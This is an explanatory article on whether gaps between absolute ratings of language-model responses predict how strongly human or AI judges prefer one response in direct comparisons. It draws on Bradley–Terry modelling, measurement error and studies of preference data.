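# Do score gaps between rated responses predict how strongly judges prefer one?

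## What a rating gap measures and what it would have to predict

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour using judgments about which responses are good. People make some of these judgments, and other language models, called AI judges, make many more. A judge can give an *absolute rating*, which scores one response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 7, or make a *direct comparison*, which picks the better of two responses to the same prompt after looking at them together. Two absolute ratings can stand in for a direct comparison, with the higher-rated response as the winner. The size of the difference between the ratings is the *rating gap*, which might seem to show how much better the winner is.

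Developers use pairs made this way in two main kinds of training. In the first, a reward model learns from the pairs to score any response, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The standard forms of both methods use only which response in each pair was preferred, though some variants also use the size of the gap.

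### How two ratings become a preference

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a typical rating scale, in which a 5 goes to a correct, clear and notably helpful response, a 3 to an acceptable one, and a 1 to an incorrect or unhelpful one. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Data from AI judges is a large exception. For *UltraFeedback*, an early and influential dataset of this sort, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had four language models answer each of about 64,000 instructions, then asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A simple way to turn such scores into pairs is to match the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

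Later projects often add a minimum gap. For the Japanese and English models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers drew four responses per prompt from the model they were training. An AI judge scored each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the developers paired the highest with the lowest. They kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. The roughly one million Chinese-language pairs in *COIG-P* (2025) also had to pass a gap threshold of 2. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers questions about European financial regulation, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues treated a pair of answers as a strong preference when three AI judges agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least 1.5 on a five-point scale. They had answers rated one at a time because an AI judge that sees two answers tends to favour whichever comes first, and because a single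 score gives a number to set a threshold on.

### Three meanings of "how strongly"

Preference strength can mean the share of judges who choose a response. It can also mean how much better a judge says one response is in a direct comparison, such as "slightly better" or "much better" (*stated strength*), or the chance that a judge makes the same choice when shown the same pair again (*stability*).

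The share of judges who prefer a response can easily differ from how strongly they prefer it and how consistently they repeat their choice. If a hundred judges all find response A slightly clearer than response B and prefer it for that reason, the share is 100 percent, but the stated strength is only "slightly". If half of the judges want brevity and half want detail, the share is 50 percent, even though both groups may say "much better" and repeat their choice a month later.

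People may be more likely to repeat a strong preference than a weak one, but the evidence is limited. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal history and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (74 percent), and in 17 of 29 where they had said "slightly better" (59 percent). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance. Overall, about a third of the choices did not repeat, though some may have moved to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the other response. In either case, even an accurate rating gap cannot reliably predict a choice that the judge would not repeat.

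The measures also differ in how useful they are for training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to rank stronger preferences above weaker ones, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses. Measuring strength by agreement among the four people raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points compared with training only on which response was preferred. Using stated strength instead raised it by 0.6 points, too small a gain to distinguish from none. This is weak evidence about stated strength, because a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label to rank against, and the agreement measure already included stated strength by counting a clear preference as a full vote and a slight one as half.

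The share of judges who prefer the higher-rated response is the most natural thing for a gap to predict, but also the hardest to observe. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a response in ordinary training data is typically compared with another only once. A single verdict shows which response a judge prefers, but not how strongly. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. A rating gap looks attractive because it can be calculated from any two ratings, without further comparisons.

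### The curve that ratings would have to follow

The usual bridge from quality to choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a hidden quality value *q* and takes the probability of preferring A to B to be a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

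When two responses are equal in quality, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The better response's chance rises to 73 percent with a quality difference of 1, 88 percent with a difference of 2, and 95 percent with a difference of 3. Each increase is smaller than the last because the probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Adding the same amount to both qualities changes nothing, since the formula uses only the difference. The probability can mean the share of judges who prefer the better response or how often one judge would choose it in repeated comparisons. The formula does not distinguish between these, and it does not include how strongly judges say they prefer a response.

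If absolute ratings measured hidden quality without error and on an even scale, the rating gap would predict direct comparisons along exactly this curve, once multiplied by a constant that converts rating points into units of quality. When Sun and colleagues raised this constant from 0.5 to 10 in simulated annotators, the annotators' error rate fell from 38 percent to 5 percent.

Rating gaps might predict judges' choices in two ways, and each claim needs different evidence. The *weak claim* is that the further apart two ratings are, the more often judges who compare the responses directly choose the higher-rated one. The *strong claim* is that equal gaps mean equally strong preferences everywhere on the scale, so that 2 against 4 is as decisive as 5 against 7. Sun and colleagues assume something close to the weak claim, that annotators pick the truly better response more often as the true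 difference grows, along a rising curve of any shape. Their assumption is about true differences, so applying it to rating gaps also requires assuming that the ratings reflect those differences.

The weak claim can hold while the strong one fails. Suppose three responses have hidden qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and a judge rates them 5, 6 and 7. Both neighbouring pairs have a rating gap of 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model, 73 percent of judges prefer the 6 to the 5, and 88 percent prefer the 7 to the 6. For the widest pair, 95 percent prefer the 7 to the 5. Agreement rises with the gap, but the same one-point gap corresponds to two different levels of agreement.

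A developer who only discards pairs with small gaps relies on the weak claim. Training that uses the size of the gap as a quantity relies on something much closer to the strong claim. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order, since changing the scores without changing their order leaves the best response on top. Kaufmann and colleagues answer that knowing how strong preferences are helps a model learn the order. For example, if people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, then B probably beats C, even if nobody has compared them. This is a good inference if the measured strengths are right.

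### What breaks the link

The most obvious problem with rating gaps is error. A judge who rates the same response twice may give it a 5 and then a 6, and the gap between two ratings includes the errors in both.

Coarse scales add ties, and AI judges use even a 0–100 scale coarsely. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored about 15,400 responses from UltraFeedback in several formats. Their 0–100 scores were equivalent to a scale with only 7 to 12 equally used levels. With yes-or-no verdicts, the top score was tied in 77 to 78 percent of prompts. Responses with a rating gap of zero can still differ in ways that the same judge can usually detect by comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5's separate 0–100 scores tied on 67 percent of pairs. GPT-5 then directly compared 3,662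 tied pairs in which the reference standard favoured one response. It named a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with 78.5 percent accuracy.

Raters also use the same scale differently. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, note that some people score too high, others score too low, and these habits can change over time. If one person rates both responses, a constant leniency cancels in the subtraction, but if different people rate them, any difference in leniency becomes part of the gap. Subtraction also doesn't remove differences in how much of the scale raters use, so one person's 4 against 6 may be another's 2 against 7.

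AI judges can also show a ceiling effect. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several of them scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS models spread their scores over the range, while the Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10. When two responses both score near the top, the scale can't show that one is far better. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) shows arithmetically that when a judge uses only a narrow range of scores, only large differences in true quality show up. If a judge maps true quality from 1 to 10 evenly onto scores from 7 to 9, for example, two responses must differ by 4.5 points of true quality before their scores differ by one.

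The ranking of responses seems more stable than the size of the gaps between their scores. For the GPT-OSS judges, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* reports that rewording the instructions changed the scale of the scores but hardly changed the ranking, with all rank correlations above 0.9. Those rankings used scores averaged over 64 calls per solution, so a single score would be less stable. Still, if a prompt's wording can widen or narrow the gaps, their size depends partly on the prompt.

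The last problem is that a judge may apply different criteria once both responses are in view, even if every rating is precise. Two fluent answers about a historical event might each earn a 6 alone, but a reader who sees them together might notice that they give different dates, check, and then clearly prefer one. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 people in each, some giving numbers and others comparing pairs. The tasks ranged from estimating ages in photographs to rating advertising taglines. The researchers turned the separate numbers into orderings and counted mistakes, or disagreements between people where no correct answer existed. These orderings did worse than direct comparisons in all seven tasks, with rates of 31 percent versus 29 percent for taglines and 46 percent versus 17 percent for distances between cities. The researchers' explanation is that people do not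 compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. However, none of the tasks involved responses from language models, and greater noise in the numbers could account for some of the difference.

Some "absolute" ratings come from a judge who sees several responses at once. Cui and colleagues put all four answers into one prompt so that GPT-4 would hold them to the same standard, which makes the ratings partly comparative. They also collected overall scores with each answer shown alone. Reward models that used either kind of rating did about equally well on three sets of human preferences. On a fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.2 percent with the joint ratings and 62.0 percent with the separate ones. The joint ratings were also split into four aspects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing the answers together.

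### How error shrinks a gap

Rating error deserves a worked example, because it does damage even when quality is perfectly real and everyone agrees on what it is. Let the true gaps between pairs of responses follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 1. Each rating adds an independent error, also bell-shaped with a variance of 1. Since a gap contains two ratings, its error has a variance of 2, and the observed gaps have a variance of 3. Only a third of the spread in observed gaps comes from quality. The best estimate of the true gap is therefore a third of the observed one:

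$$E[\text{true gap} \mid \text{observed gap} = 1] = \frac{1}{1 + 2} \times 1 = \frac{1}{3}$$

Averaging three independent raters per response cuts the error variance of the gap from 2 to 2/3, and the estimate rises to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Putting these true gaps through the Bradley–Terry formula, with one rating point equal to one unit of quality, gives the following for an observed gap of 1:

| Raters per response | Expected true gap | Chance that the higher-rated response is truly better | Expected share of judges preferring it |
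|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 66% | 57% |
| Three | 0.60 | 83% | 63% |
| Ratings without error | 1.00 | 100% | 73% |

With one rater per response, a one-point gap raises the expected share only from 50 to 57 percent. A plot of rating gaps against direct comparisons would be nearly flat, and someone might conclude from it that the judges had no consistent idea of quality, though in this example measurement error is the only cause. Averaging reduces only errors that are independent. If all three raters overrate long answers, averaging their ratings doesn't reduce that bias.

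The shrinkage depends on how much the responses really differ, so a developer can't correct for it by multiplying every gap by a third. If the responses all come from one model and are so alike that the variance of the true gaps is 0.25, the same observed gap of 1 implies a true gap of about 0.11. Comparing only the highest and lowest ratings exaggerates the gap further. If four responses are equally good and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest ratings will differ by about 2.1 points on average. A minimum gap of 2 between the best and worst of four is therefore less demanding than it sounds, though how much less depends on the size of the particular AI judge's errors.

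## Separate annotators rate and compare the same responses

The direct way to test rating gaps is to collect both absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses and check one against the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) did this with crowdworkers and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as an AI judge. Its main finding is that the two methods gave different verdicts on about 60 percent of pairs. There were three possible verdicts, including a tie, and in most of the disagreements one method gave a tie.

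### How the experiment worked

All the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model made by training LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions with answers. Bansal and colleagues had it write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, which gave about 42,000 pairs with both kinds of judgment. Far better models have long since replaced Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the AI results are not a guide to how current AI judges perform.

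For the human annotations, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen workers rated the responses and thirteen others compared them, with four people judging each item. Any difference between the two methods' results could therefore also come from differences between these two small groups. The researchers gave both groups the same guidelines, asking them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment.

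The researchers combined the answers of three of the four workers into one verdict per pair. They took the majority vote for comparisons and the average for ratings, probably rounded to a whole number. The paper describes rounding only for a related check of annotator agreement, but the large number of tied ratings is consistent with rounding here too. Rounding can easily create ties. For example, if one response is rated 5, 5 and 6 and the other 4, 5 and 5, both averages round to 5.

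"Equal" meant different things for the human workers and the AI judge. The workers could choose "equally good/bad" but were told to use it sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick one of the two responses, so the researchers asked it twice, with the order reversed, and recorded "equal" if it picked a different response the second time. Some of these ties may reflect little preference between the responses, and others may reflect a bias towards whichever response came first or second.

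### Where the 60 percent comes from

The tables give the share of all pairs that received each combination of verdicts. The rows show which response had the higher absolute rating, and the columns show the result of the direct comparison. The first table covers the 500 pairs that people judged.

| Ratings (people) | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
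| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The second covers the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

| Ratings (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 57.4% |
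| Response 1 higher | 9.7% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| Response 2 higher | 9.7% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 21.0% |
| Total | 47.1% | 26.5% | 26.4% | |

The two methods agree in the cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6 percent for people and 42.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The rest is the inconsistency: 59.4 percent and 58.0 percent. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round.)

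The ratings favour one response and the comparison favours the other in only 14.2 percent of the pairs that people judged and 8.9 percent of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. In the remaining inconsistent pairs, only one of the two methods produced a tie. These pairs make up about three quarters of all inconsistent pairs for people and 85 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

For people, ratings and comparisons both named a winner in 41.5 percent of pairs and named the same winner in 27.3 percent, so they agreed in 66 percent of the pairs where both named one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the corresponding figures were 23.2 and 14.3 percent, or 62 percent agreement. Random verdicts would agree about half the time, so the ratings give only a little information about which response wins the comparison. The 66 percent figure for people rests on roughly 200 pairs and could be off by six or seven points either way,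 so it doesn't show that people were more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Ties do not fully explain the low agreement between ratings and comparisons. If the two were unrelated, but each kept its own share of ties and wins, they would still match on 33 percent of pairs for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The observed rates of 41 and 42 percent are not much higher.

Equal ratings were also a poor predictor of ties when the responses were compared directly. People judged two responses equal 33 percent of the time when their ratings matched and 30 percent of the time when their ratings differed. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 48 and 46 percent. If rating gaps measured preference strength well, ties should have been much more likely when the gap was zero.

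One reason is that the ratings were bunched together. About 80 percent of responses scored above 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6, while people often gave a 7. Many tied pairs probably differed in ways the scale was too coarse to record. Much stronger judges still have this problem. GPT-5's separate scores often tied in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, but it called only 3.9 percent of pairs equal when it compared them directly.

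### How much the treatment of ties matters elsewhere

Bansal and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which was inconsistent on 50 percent of pairs. The sample was apparently 50 comparisons, which would put the margin of error at about 14 points either way, although the paper reports 4. They did not report how many of the inconsistencies were ties.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's separate scores with its own direct comparisons on 80 conversation questions. The two methods agreed on 70 percent of votes when ties counted as a verdict, and on 97 percent when only definite winners counted. This suggests that they may nearly always pick the same winner when neither gives a tie. Human experts who compared the same responses agreed with each other 63 percent of the time with ties and 81 percent without.

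The 97 percent is much higher than the 62 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo partly because GPT-4 was a better judge and partly because the responses were easier to tell apart. In the MT-Bench experiment they came from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, whereas Bansal and colleagues drew all five answers to an instruction from one small model. When responses are that alike, the same amount of rating error is more likely to change which one scores higher.

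Recent work shows the same sensitivity to ties. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests AI judges on web development, leaving out ties substantially raised every judge's agreement rate. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and compares an automated judge's scores with people's choices. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement stayed between 51 and 53 percent, whether the cutoff for a tie was a score gap of 0, 2 or 5 points.

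Leaving out ties removes the pairs that are hardest to judge. The 66 percent agreement for people covers only the two fifths of pairs where neither method produced a tie. To know how often ratings would supply a usable and correct training pair, a developer needs both the share of ties and the agreement on the remaining pairs.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 students do both tasks. The students rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in 720 pairs. A student's ratings and comparisons matched 60 percent of the time, or 88 percent if "no preference" counts as compatible with any verdict.

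On that lenient count, the crowdworkers' ratings and comparisons would be compatible on about 86 percent of pairs. The strict figure is more informative, because the lenient one overstates agreement for judges who often tie. Someone who always answered "no preference" would score 100 percent. When two different students compared the same pair, they agreed 59 percent of the time, so switching between rating and comparing changed verdicts about as often as switching judges did.

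### Wider gaps in the consistent pairs

The results so far concern only direction. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the average rating gap for pairs in which one response was rated higher, grouped by the result of the direct comparison.

| Result of the direct comparison | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the ratings | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| Opposite winner | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Equal | 1.29 | 1.12 |

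Score gaps were wider when the comparison favored the higher-rated response, as the weak claim predicts. The difference was 0.3 points for people and only 0.1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With tens of thousands of pairs, a difference of 0.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help much in deciding which pairs to trust.

These averages give the typical gap for each outcome, but a developer knows the gap and wants to predict the outcome. Very different relationships between gap and agreement can produce the same averages. Suppose every gap in the human data was either 1 or 2 points. The averages and the table of verdicts would then imply that ratings and comparisons agreed on 53 percent of the decisive pairs with a one-point gap and 80 percent of those with a two-point gap, so a minimum gap of 2 would be an excellent filter. If every gap was instead either 1 or 4 points, the same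 numbers would imply 63 percent agreement at one point and 80 percent at four. The data would then contain no two-point gaps, and agreement would rise far more slowly as the gap grew.

Finding the real curve requires agreement figures for each size of gap. *ReFigBench* provides these, and its agreement rises from roughly even for gaps below two points to 87.0 percent for gaps above ten. Testing the strong claim would also require separating gaps by their position on the scale. The averages in *Peering Through Preferences* pool them, so a 2 against a 3 counts the same as a 6 against a 7.

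The students also said whether the better response was "a little" or "much" better. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of 0.55 between the rating gap and this stated strength, after trimming gaps larger than two points. But both measures were positive or negative depending on which response was ahead, so agreement about the winner could produce much of the correlation even if the size of the gap didn't predict the strength of the preference.

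Bansal and colleagues found another sign that the inconsistent pairs were close. They scored each worker's comparison as +1 if it favored the first response, −1 if it favored the second and 0 for "equal", then added up the four values for each pair. They call the average result a "variation score", although a high score means that the workers agreed. It was 0.50 for consistent pairs and 0.36 for inconsistent pairs.

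The researchers do not say how they turned the sums into these averages, but the numbers are plausible only if they took the absolute value of each sum and divided it by four, so that a unanimous choice scores 1. On that reading, four people choosing at random would score about 0.33 on average if they called 30 percent of pairs equal, and 0.375 if they never did. The inconsistent pairs therefore score close to what random choice would produce, and even the consistent pairs are far from unanimous. This fits the idea that ratings and comparisons disagree mainly when judges have no strong preference. But the scores are grouped by consistency, not by the size of the rating gap, so they don't show whether a larger gap goes with a larger share of judges preferring one response.

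### Noise or different criteria

Bansal and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not just noise, and that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. To look into this, they asked annotators to explain their judgments on 50 pairs, again using separate groups for rating and comparing.

One instruction was to explain what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, and it came with a long passage about the series. The first response summarised the passage, while the second copied it word for word until it ran out of space. The raters gave the summary a 5 and the copy a 4, and one complained that the copy "simply copies the input and is truncated". All three people who compared the responses preferred the copy, because it had more detail.

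In another case, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Raters gave the first response a 4 and the second a 2, marking the second down heavily for breaking the rules. Two of the three people who compared them chose the second, one because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". By contrast, when one response correctly named Manchester United's top goalscorer and the other invented one, the ratings were 7 and 1. Everyone who compared those two responses chose the correct one.

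The first two examples make it plausible that people change criteria between tasks, but they don't establish it. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser responses higher but favour accuracy in comparisons. Both examples show roughly the opposite, with raters penalising the fuller response and comparers preferring it. Length doesn't reveal a general pattern either, since the preferred and rejected responses in people's comparisons both averaged 49.5 words. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the apparent change in criteria may be a difference in taste.

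In a further test, annotators saw both responses together but rated each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. The winners implied by these ratings were inconsistent with those implied by the original, separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 pairs. Both sets of judgments were ratings, so the switch from ratings to choices can't be the only cause of inconsistency.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that seeing both responses changes what annotators pay attention to. They may be right, but their test lacks a baseline because they do not report how often a second set of separate ratings would have been inconsistent with the first. On average, one worker's rating differed by 1.08 points from the combined rating of three others, and the typical gap between two responses was hardly any larger. With errors of that size and so many ties, repeating the same task with new people would also have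 changed many verdicts.

The paper reports that using a different three of the four workers barely changed the overall inconsistency, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This makes the 60 percent figure look stable, but it is little evidence about noise, because any two such groups share at least two people and the figure can be stable when each group's ratings are equally noisy.

### Training on each kind of judgment

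The researchers then used only GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments to train two reward models, one to predict the numerical ratings and the other to predict the winners of direct comparisons. The second used a Bradley–Terry loss and excluded ties. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a method called *best-of-64*. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the selected responses against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

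Each model did better when responses were evaluated the way its training data had been. When people compared responses directly, using the comparison-trained model to pick responses raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, while using the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4 points and the rating-trained model by 5. That difference is negligible, since a win rate on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about 4 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluations also favored the comparison-trained model under comparisons and the rating-trained model under ratings.

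The two reward models differed in their training loss as well as their data, so the loss might have caused the reversal. To check, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained another reward model on them, using the same loss as the comparison-trained model. These runs used RoBERTa-Large, a smaller and older language model, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

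| Training data for the reward model | Evaluated by comparisons | Evaluated by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, as numbers | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings, turned into winners | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The reversal remains but is smaller, so the judgments themselves seem to matter as well as the loss. A test in the same format as the training data can therefore exaggerate how much the training helped.

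The bottom two rows also hint at how much the numerical ratings add. Turning ratings into winners discards the size of every gap and the 57 percent of pairs that were tied, yet the win rate rose by 1.1 points under one evaluation and fell by 1.7 under the other, both well within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't test training on gaps, because the model that used numbers learned each response's rating separately.

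The reversal was also weaker when the researchers used the reward models more realistically, by training Alpaca-7B itself on the responses they picked. Comparison-based training led by 1.3 points when evaluated with comparisons (43.3 against 42.0 percent) and trailed by 1 point when evaluated with ratings (43.0 against 44.0 percent).

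## How often judges side with the higher-rated item at small and large gaps

To choose a minimum rating gap, a developer needs to know how often judges side with the higher-rated response at small and large gaps. The average gaps in *Peering Through Preferences* don't show this. Several other studies provide better evidence, but many of them cover items such as news posts, mathematical proofs or paintings rather than chatbot answers. They also differ in who gave the ratings and who made the comparisons, which affects how much they reveal about training data.

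### Early thresholds and scales

Machine translation researchers required a minimum gap between ratings well before chatbot developers did. The metrics tasks at the annual Conference on Machine Translation test whether automatic measures of translation quality agree with people, who rate translations from 0 to 100. Between 2017 and 2019, the organisers often had too few ratings of each sentence to take a reliable average, so they compared pairs of translations of the same sentence instead. They counted the higher-rated translation as better only if the ratings differed by at least 25 points, and left out closer pairs because the two translations might have been equally good.

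Requiring a gap of a quarter of the scale was a sensible precaution, similar to the two-point minimum on a ten-point scale in *LLM-jp-4* and *COIG-P*. But the converted pairs replaced direct comparisons, so they can't show how often people comparing the same two translations would have picked the higher-rated one.

In a study of visual quality, *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons and the Importance of Cross-Content Comparisons* (2018), Zerman and colleagues compared average ratings (mean opinion scores, or MOS) with a quality scale they calculated from people's direct comparisons. The relationship was close to a straight line for any one piece of content, but the line differed between pieces of content, so the same rating gap went with a stronger preference for some content than for other content. If the same holds for language models, a two-point gap could go with a stronger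 preference on one prompt than on another, even when the ratings are averages over many people.

A correlation measures how closely score gaps and judges' choices move together, but it doesn't show how often judges prefer the higher-rated response at a particular gap. Comparing close pairs with other pairs shows whether closeness matters, but not how large a gap must be to reliably predict the judges' choice. To find that out, a developer needs to know how often judges agree with the ratings at each gap size, with enough pairs at each size to trust the figure.

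### A correlation between AI scores and human votes

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients. As in ordinary preference data, an AI judge scored model responses and people compared them. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored responses from this model and others on three checklists of caregiving quality, and the researchers averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1.

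To check these scores, ten annotators (six caregivers and four experts in the field) compared 400 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response from the trained model and one from another model. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or calling a tie. The majority vote decided the result, and a three-way split counted as a tie.

The difference in AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human vote, where 1 means the same order. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI judge captures the strength of a preference as well as its direction. The correlation alone isn't enough to show this, because agreement about the winner can produce much of it, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study.

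A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are no ties, each side wins half the time, and the size of the gap has nothing to do with the vote. If *a* is the share of pairs in which the AI scores and the people favour the same response, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(2a - 1)$$

With *a* at 88 percent, this gives 0.66. So a judge could produce the reported correlation by getting the winner right often enough, even if its gaps carried no information about preference strength.

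Song and colleagues treated differences of up to 0.05 between AI scores as ties and larger ones as wins. The resulting verdicts matched the human majority on 81.3 percent of pairs and differed on the other 75. In 51 of those 75, the majority called a tie but the scores differed by more than 0.05. In the other 24, the majority preferred the side with the lower score. There was therefore no pair in which the scores were within 0.05 and the majority preferred one side.

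The researchers chose 0.05 because it was the median score difference among the pairs that people tied. About half of the human ties must then lie below it and half above, which allows a rough reconstruction:

| AI score difference | Pairs | People chose the higher-scored response | People tied | People chose the lower-scored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | about 50 | none | all | none |
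| More than 0.05 | about 350 | about 79% | about 15% | about 7% |

Small gaps seem to mark pairs that people couldn't choose between. But in the data from Bansal and colleagues, people were hardly more likely to call two responses equal when the ratings were tied than when they differed. The results probably differ partly because an average over three checklists can take many more values than a seven-point rating, so a very small gap is more informative.

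Still, the break at 0.05 is suspiciously clean. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so at least a few of the closest 50 pairs would probably have a majority for one side. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same 400 pairs. Moving it between 0.03 and 0.08 made little difference to overall agreement, but a new set of pairs would be a better test.

Wider score gaps may also go with stronger preferences, in the sense that more judges prefer the same response. Annotators agreed with each other far more when the trained model's opponent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small untrained model, than when it was GPT-5.4. Chance-corrected agreement (*kappa*, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.78 with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 with GPT-5.4. The average score gap was also wider with Qwen3.5-9B. In the study's main evaluation, the trained model averaged 0.82 for caregiving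 quality, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for GPT-5.4.

A developer would hope for this pattern, but it is based on two opponents, and the size of the gap may not fully explain it. Some annotators, explaining their choices in the close GPT-5.4 pairs, gave more weight to natural conversation, while others gave more to calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task. A score that measures only caregiving quality can't capture these differing priorities.

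### Close pairs against all pairs

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts close pairs with all pairs. The roles are reversed in this study, with people giving the ratings and AI judges making the comparisons. The material came from iNews, a dataset in which people in the UK rated their own reactions to Facebook news posts from 1 to 7 on *valence* (how negative or positive they felt), *arousal* (how calm or activated) and *dominance* (how controlled or in control).

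Five AI judges, all GPT or Gemini models, compared pairs of combinations, each consisting of a person's profile and a screenshot of a post, and said which would have the higher rating. Some pairs matched one person with two posts, and others matched two people with the same post. The researchers took a majority vote and used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn the wins and losses into a single ranking. They then checked the ranking against the human ratings of 4,897 combinations.

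| What people rated | Match on all pairs with different ratings | Match on pairs one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 78% | 68% |
| Dominance | 75% | 68% |
| Arousal | 71% | 63% |

Agreement was 7 to 10 points lower on the closest pairs, as the weak claim predicts. The true contrast between small and large gaps must be wider than this, because "all pairs" includes the one-point pairs. If a share *p* of the pairs are one point apart, then

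$$\text{match on all pairs} = p \times \text{match at one point} + (1 - p) \times \text{match at two points or more}$$

For valence, if 40 percent of the pairs were one point apart, judges would have to side with the higher-rated item in about 85 percent of the remaining pairs. If half were one point apart, the figure would be about 89 percent. The calculation can't show whether agreement jumps at a gap of two points and then stays level or keeps rising up to six points, a difference that matters to a developer choosing between a minimum gap of 2 and a minimum gap of 3.

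Shi and colleagues also had two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, score each combination separately from 1 to 7, and the scores showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's scores matched the human order for valence on 76 percent of all pairs and 66 percent of the one-point pairs, compared with 77 and 67 percent when it compared the pairs directly. Gemini's agreement on valence was about the same with either method. Comparing instead of scoring helped most on dominance, where it raised agreement by about four percentage points for each model. Some of that gain may come from ties, since two scores on a seven-point scale can easily be equal and the researchers counted each tie as half a match. The gap between the human ratings affected agreement more than the choice of method did.

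The study has limits as evidence about preference data. Most pairs in the table were never compared directly. The 4,897 combinations form about 12 million possible pairs, and the judges made 232,000 comparisons for each kind of reaction, so the order within at least 98 percent of pairs is inferred through chains of other comparisons. Most pairs also involve two different people reacting to two different posts, so some gaps may only reflect one person's leniency.

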